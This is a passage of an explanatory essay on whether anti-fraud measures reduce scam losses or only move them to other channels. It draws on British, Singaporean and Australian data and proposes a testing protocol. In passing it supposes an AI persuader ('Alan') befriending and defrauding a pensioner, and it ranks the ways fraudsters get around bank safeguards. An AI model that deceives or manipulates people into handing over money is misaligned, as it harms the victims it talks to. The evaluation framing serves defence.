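Only limits on contact address this kind of harm. They would have to be strict, because people in the month-long experiment grew attached after less than three and a half hours of conversation. Ruth may not want such limits at all. She can agree in January that a large payment should wait a week, because she can picture losing her savings. Asking her to give up a friend she enjoys talking to is much harder when the only reason to suspect the friend is that it has never asked her for anything.

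## Testing whether harm has fallen or moved elsewhere

Suppose Ruth's bank brings in holds and regular reviews, and a year later its customers are losing half as much to fraud through bank transfers. The fraudsters may have given up, or they may have started sending someone to collect cash at the door. The latter would be *displacement*, the movement of an attack to another channel, method or victim after one route closes. The bank might never learn of it, since a cash withdrawal looks the same whatever the customer does with the money.

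### How fraud moves and how protection spreads

A fraud group that loses one route can switch channels, for instance from phone calls to iMessage. It can also change its method and ask for gold bars instead of a transfer, target customers of a bank that has no holds, or wait for a police crackdown to end.

Protection can also spread to people or places that the measure doesn't cover, which is called a *diffusion of benefits*. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives two reasons. Offenders often don't know how far a measure reaches, so they avoid more than it covers, and some decide that the crime is no longer worth the effort. If fraudsters can't tell which of a bank's customers have locked their savings, they may avoid the bank altogether, which would also protect customers who never set a lock.

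### What criminologists have found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder to commit. Most evaluations tested for side effects in several ways.

| What might change | Checks | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
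| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare how much crime moved elsewhere with how much was prevented. On average, less crime moved than was prevented. The percentages are only a rough guide because, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains, the reviewers recorded whether results were "consistent with" displacement.

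CREST's later review, *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, found displacement more often. Of the 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 found some, and 30 of the 33 that looked for diffusion found it. Part of the difference may arise because CREST counted studies, while the earlier review counted individual checks. The evaluations in the earlier review made between five and six checks each on average, and a study that makes several checks is more likely to find displacement or diffusion in at least one of them.

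Some of CREST's examples are closer to fraud than street crime is. After security improved at the port of Rotterdam, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking, passing on information and access cards. A fraud group that can't get past a bank's checks might similarly recruit someone who works there.

These reviews are a weak guide to online fraud. Nearly half of the earlier review's checks looked for crime moving to another place. Burglars dislike unfamiliar streets, but Alan can reach another victim as easily as he can reach Ruth. Offenders who make a living from crime are also more likely to find another way to commit it than, say, a casual shoplifter. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that researchers can miss displacement when offenders switch to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

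Fraud doesn't always move elsewhere. When Sweden introduced new identification procedures for cheques, cheque fraud fell sharply and researchers found no sign that offenders had switched to other crimes.

### Name checks on British payments

Closer evidence comes from Confirmation of Payee, a British service that compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if they differ. The six largest banking groups, which handled about 90% of transfers, had mostly introduced it by July 2020, but many smaller firms had not.

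Fraudsters responded by changing where they received the money. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, the scams that the name check can catch fell at receiving firms that offered it and rose at those that didn't, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021). Some fraudsters also told victims that the bank had just opened a "safe" account for them, so the name wouldn't match yet. Others used accounts whose names did match.

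In the Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022), the estimated effect on these scams disappears within two years.

| Period, starting in the third quarter of 2020 | Change in value | Change in number |
|---|---|---|
| To the third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| To the fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| To the first quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| To the second quarter of 2022 | No discernible effect | No discernible effect |

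Even the early reductions may be overstated, because the regulator measured them relative to firms without the check. Suppose firms with the check and firms without it each receive 100 scams a month, and 20 then move from the first group to the second. The firms with the check now receive 80 and the others 120, so the check appears to have cut scams by a third, although the total is still 200.

The check had a clearer effect on honest mistakes, where nobody is trying to get past it. The value of payments that customers accidentally sent to the wrong account fell by 35% in the check's first full year at the big banks.

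By 2022, firms without the check handled less than 5% of payments by value but received 15% to 20% of the money lost to these scams. The regulator ordered about 400 more firms to adopt it by October 2024. A supplier had told the regulator that in another European country, where the check covered nearly all payments, fraud and mistaken payments had both fallen by more than three-quarters. The regulator thought this might overstate what Britain could expect. But such a large fall fits the earlier pattern, since fraudsters have few firms without the check left to use when coverage is nearly complete.

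### Looking for displacement in Singapore

Singapore publishes enough detail to look for displacement across a whole country. Scam cases fell by 27.6% in 2025 and were 14.4% lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Losses fell by 17.9% in both periods, to S$913.1 million and S$410.6 million.

The next table uses Singapore Police Force figures on how scammers first reached their victims. The "everything else" row is the total minus the other rows.

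| First contact | Cases, first half of 2025 | Cases, first half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 3,206 | 1,631 | −1,575 |
| Social media | 5,883 | 4,488 | −1,395 |
| Messaging apps | 4,731 | 4,636 | −95 |
| Online shopping | 1,857 | 1,890 | +33 |
| Everything else | 3,967 | 4,176 | +209 |
| Total | 19,644 | 16,821 | −2,823 |

Phone-call cases fell by 49.1%. If the callers had all switched to messaging apps and succeeded as often there, messaging cases would probably have risen by well over a thousand, but they fell slightly. The two rows that rose gained only 242 cases combined.

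The messaging row could still hide some displacement, since messaging cases might have fallen much further if nobody had moved to those services. WhatsApp cases fell by 6.6% and Telegram cases by 2.1%. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* puts the two apps' share of messaging cases a year earlier at about 90%, so together they must have lost about 200 cases. Because the total fell by only 95, other messaging services must have gained at least 100. The iMessage phishing described earlier is consistent with this. Singapore's 2026 code for messaging services applies to iMessage and Google's messaging app.

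Social media shows a similar pattern in 2025. Based on the Singapore Police Force's percentages, cases on TikTok rose by 37.8%, or about 750, while cases on Facebook and Instagram together fell by roughly 4,800. Even if every extra TikTok case had moved from the other two platforms, these cases would account for less than a sixth of that fall. TikTok cases then fell by 16.2% in the first half of 2026.

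### Gold, cash and cryptocurrency

The clearest sign of displacement in Singapore is a change in how victims pay. The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) reports that victims handed over gold bars in at least 131 cases in 2025. The police think scammers are turning to gold to avoid stricter bank checks and better detection of the accounts they use to receive money. In 2026 victims were also giving couriers cash, luxury watches, and bank cards with their PINs.

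The police haven't published the total value of the gold. If those victims lost S$72,000 each, the average for fake-official scams that year, the gold would be worth about S$9.5 million. National losses fell by S$199 million in 2025, and the national figure should already include any gold that victims reported. The handovers show that some fraudsters adapted, but there were probably too few handovers to cancel out the improvement.

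Cryptocurrency losses fell by 43.0% in the first half of 2026, from S$114.9 million to S$65.5 million. If scammers had simply gone back to ordinary money, those losses should have risen, but they fell too, from S$385.3 million to S$345.1 million. However, the police count a loss as cryptocurrency only if the cryptocurrency leaves the victim's own account or wallet. If a victim pays for fake cryptocurrency by bank transfer, the loss counts as ordinary money.

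These falls in losses may also be overstated, because the police revise their figures upwards. They first reported losses of S$456.4 million for the first half of 2025, including S$81.6 million in cryptocurrency, and later raised both. Comparing the first published figure for each year gives smaller falls:

all losses: (456.4 − 410.6) / 456.4 ≈ 10%

cryptocurrency: (81.6 − 65.5) / 81.6 ≈ 20%

The number of cases hardly changed on revision, so the 14.4% fall in cases is more reliable.

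### Increases that probably have other causes

Losses to business email fraud rose by 193.1% in the first half of 2026, to S$57.3 million. Some fraudsters may have switched to it from other scams, but these figures aren't enough to establish that. The rise is measured against an unusually low year, as companies lost S$88.5 million this way in 2024 and only S$35.3 million in 2025. There were also only 262 cases, so a few very large ones could account for much of the increase. And fraudsters who phone pensioners would need different skills to imitate a supplier's invoices.

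Online shopping scams rose by 625 cases. Pokémon trading cards accounted for 326 of these, because sellers began taking deposits for cards they promised to deliver months later. A craze for the cards explains that part of the rise better than stricter rules on phone calls do.

A change in police activity can also look like displacement. In the first half of 2026, the police took down 72% more scam websites than a year earlier and cut off 19% fewer mobile lines. They say this fits a move from phones to online platforms, but also that they have become much better at taking down websites. If the police look harder for scam websites, they will find more, even if fraudsters haven't built more.

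### Why nobody can say which measure worked

Like the earlier figures for online platforms, the national totals are hard to interpret because too many measures began at about the same time. Five took effect in the nine months from July 2025: restriction orders, the half-of-balance rule, limits on the accounts of people who had helped scammers, caning for scam offences and a cap on SIM cards. Each applied to the whole country, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. The police suggest only "cautiously" that their strategy made scams harder to carry out.

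The fall in phone-call cases has several possible explanations. By mid-2026 more than 1.3 million subscribers were blocking calls from abroad, and the SIM cap made local numbers harder to get. But cases in which a caller poses as an old friend fell from 1,052 to 353, which could account for more than two-fifths of the total fall. Perhaps so many people had heard of this trick that it stopped working, in which case the network rules contributed less.

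### Fewer reports in Australia, but no lower losses

A test should count both scam cases and the money lost. *Scammers fleece Aussies of almost $250m in three months* (Black, 2026) reports that Australian scam reports and losses were both about a sixth lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The consumer regulator warned against drawing conclusions from a single quarter.

That was sensible. For the first half of the year, Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, gives an 11% fall in reports and a 1% rise in losses, to A$554.1 million. The average loss per report therefore rose by

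1.01 / 0.89 − 1 ≈ 13%

This could mean that fraudsters had moved from many small scams to fewer large ones, or that people had learned to avoid the small ones, which would raise the average even if fraudsters changed nothing. The magazine compares these figures with "the previous period" without saying which period that was, so the time of year may also matter.

The Australian bank Bankwest said its customers' scam losses fell by 43% in the year to June 2026. The bank may have protected them well, or fraudsters may have moved to customers of other banks. The national total hardly changed over a partly overlapping period, so Bankwest's figure alone can't show which happened.

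### A fall of 100 and a rise of 60

Suppose a bank introduces a hold, and its customers' losses by transfer then fall by $100,000 a month. Their losses in cash, gold and cryptocurrency rise by $60,000. In thousands of dollars:

net reduction = 100 − 60 = 40

share displaced = 60 / 100 = 60%

A bank that counts only transfers will report a saving of 100. The hold is still worthwhile if it costs honest customers less than 40.

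That calculation assumes the hold caused the whole rise. If losses in cash and gold also rose by 25 in a similar group of customers without the hold, then only 35 of the 60 moved because of it, and the net reduction is 65.

Recovery could change the result in the other direction. If banks get back a quarter of the money lost by transfer and none of the gold or cash, the fall of 100 saves victims only 75. Subtracting the original rise of 60 leaves a benefit of 15. An evaluation should therefore record both what victims first lose and what they never get back.

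### Running a better test

A bank or phone maker can learn more than these national figures show if it plans the test before introducing the measure.

1. Decide what counts as harm, across every channel. For Ruth's bank, that includes cash, gold, gift cards, loans and payments through other banks. The bank can't see most of these, so it should also survey a random sample of its customers.
2. Record at least a year of losses beforehand, by channel and type of scam. A year covers seasonal changes, and the breakdown makes a craze like the one for Pokémon cards easier to spot. Later comparisons should use figures that have had the same time to be revised.
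3. Introduce the measure in stages, choosing at random which customers get it first. Watch for fraud moving to the customers who are still waiting, since that would make the measure look better than it is.
4. Give testers the full rules, a budget and a few weeks to get around them. They can practise on volunteers with dummy accounts who have agreed to be deceived at some point. Record the cheapest route that works.
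5. Count false positives and legitimate actions that people abandon. Name checks accounted for about a quarter of abandoned payments at four British firms, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, but customers rarely tell their bank whether an abandoned payment was a scam. The bank could ring a sample of them to find out.
6. Repeat the measurements after six months, a year and two years. A British evaluation that ended in 2021 would have missed the disappearance of the name check's effect.

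Large losses are rare, so the third step needs a lot of customers. Suppose one customer in a thousand suffers a large loss each year and the measure prevents 30% of these losses. With 100,000 customers in each group, the bank would expect about 100 large losses a year without the measure and 70 with it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. With 10,000 in each group, it would expect about 10 and 7, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

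The fourth step can also measure the effect of the capability gap. The testers could run the same attacks with an older AI persuader and with the best one available. If a confirmation pop-up fails 40% of the time against the older model and 70% against the newer one, it will probably fail more often as models improve. If a signature check stops both equally well, the newer model's greater skill made no difference. The comparison takes a few weeks, so the bank can repeat it each time a much better model appears instead of waiting for another year of losses.

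### What each way around costs

The results of the fourth step are most useful as a list of how hard each measure is to get around. The question is still whether getting around a measure requires something that greater persuasive skill doesn't provide. This ranking, from easiest to hardest, is a judgement based on the cases so far.

| Way around | What the fraud group needs | How far better persuasion helps |
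|---|---|---|
| A new account or messaging app | A few minutes | Almost completely, since Ruth only has to accept the contact |
| Coaching past a warning | A plausible explanation | Completely |
| Another bank or a cryptocurrency exchange | Ruth's help in opening an account | Mostly, since she can pass the identity check honestly |
| Somebody else's bank account | A person willing to lend it | Partly, since the group can deceive that person too |
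| A courier | Someone nearby who risks arrest | Partly, for the same reason |
| Physical access to Ruth's phone, or an insider at her bank | Presence, or a dishonest employee | A little |
| A secret key | Theft or a technical flaw | Hardly at all, unless its holder can be talked into using it |

Accounts are so easy to replace that removing them may achieve little by itself. Singapore police shut down more than 37,500 WhatsApp lines in the first half of 2026, yet scam cases on WhatsApp fell by only 6.6%. If Ruth's guardian limits Alan on one app, Alan can ask Ruth to install another. The limit has to cover every app on her phone and any she installs later.

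Couriers cost more because each one can visit only so many homes and may be caught. In Singapore, anyone who launders scam proceeds, including gold, can face up to 12 strokes of the cane. But the courier takes this risk instead of the fraud group, which can sometimes recruit couriers with a false story about a delivery job. Scammers have also told victims to leave valuables at an agreed place so the courier never has to meet the victim.

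A courier may still be worth the cost to a group targeting someone with as much to lose as Ruth. A group that expects to collect $200,000 can easily afford to pay a courier $2,000. A cumulative limit that includes cash would slow the group down, but the group could still send someone for her jewellery.
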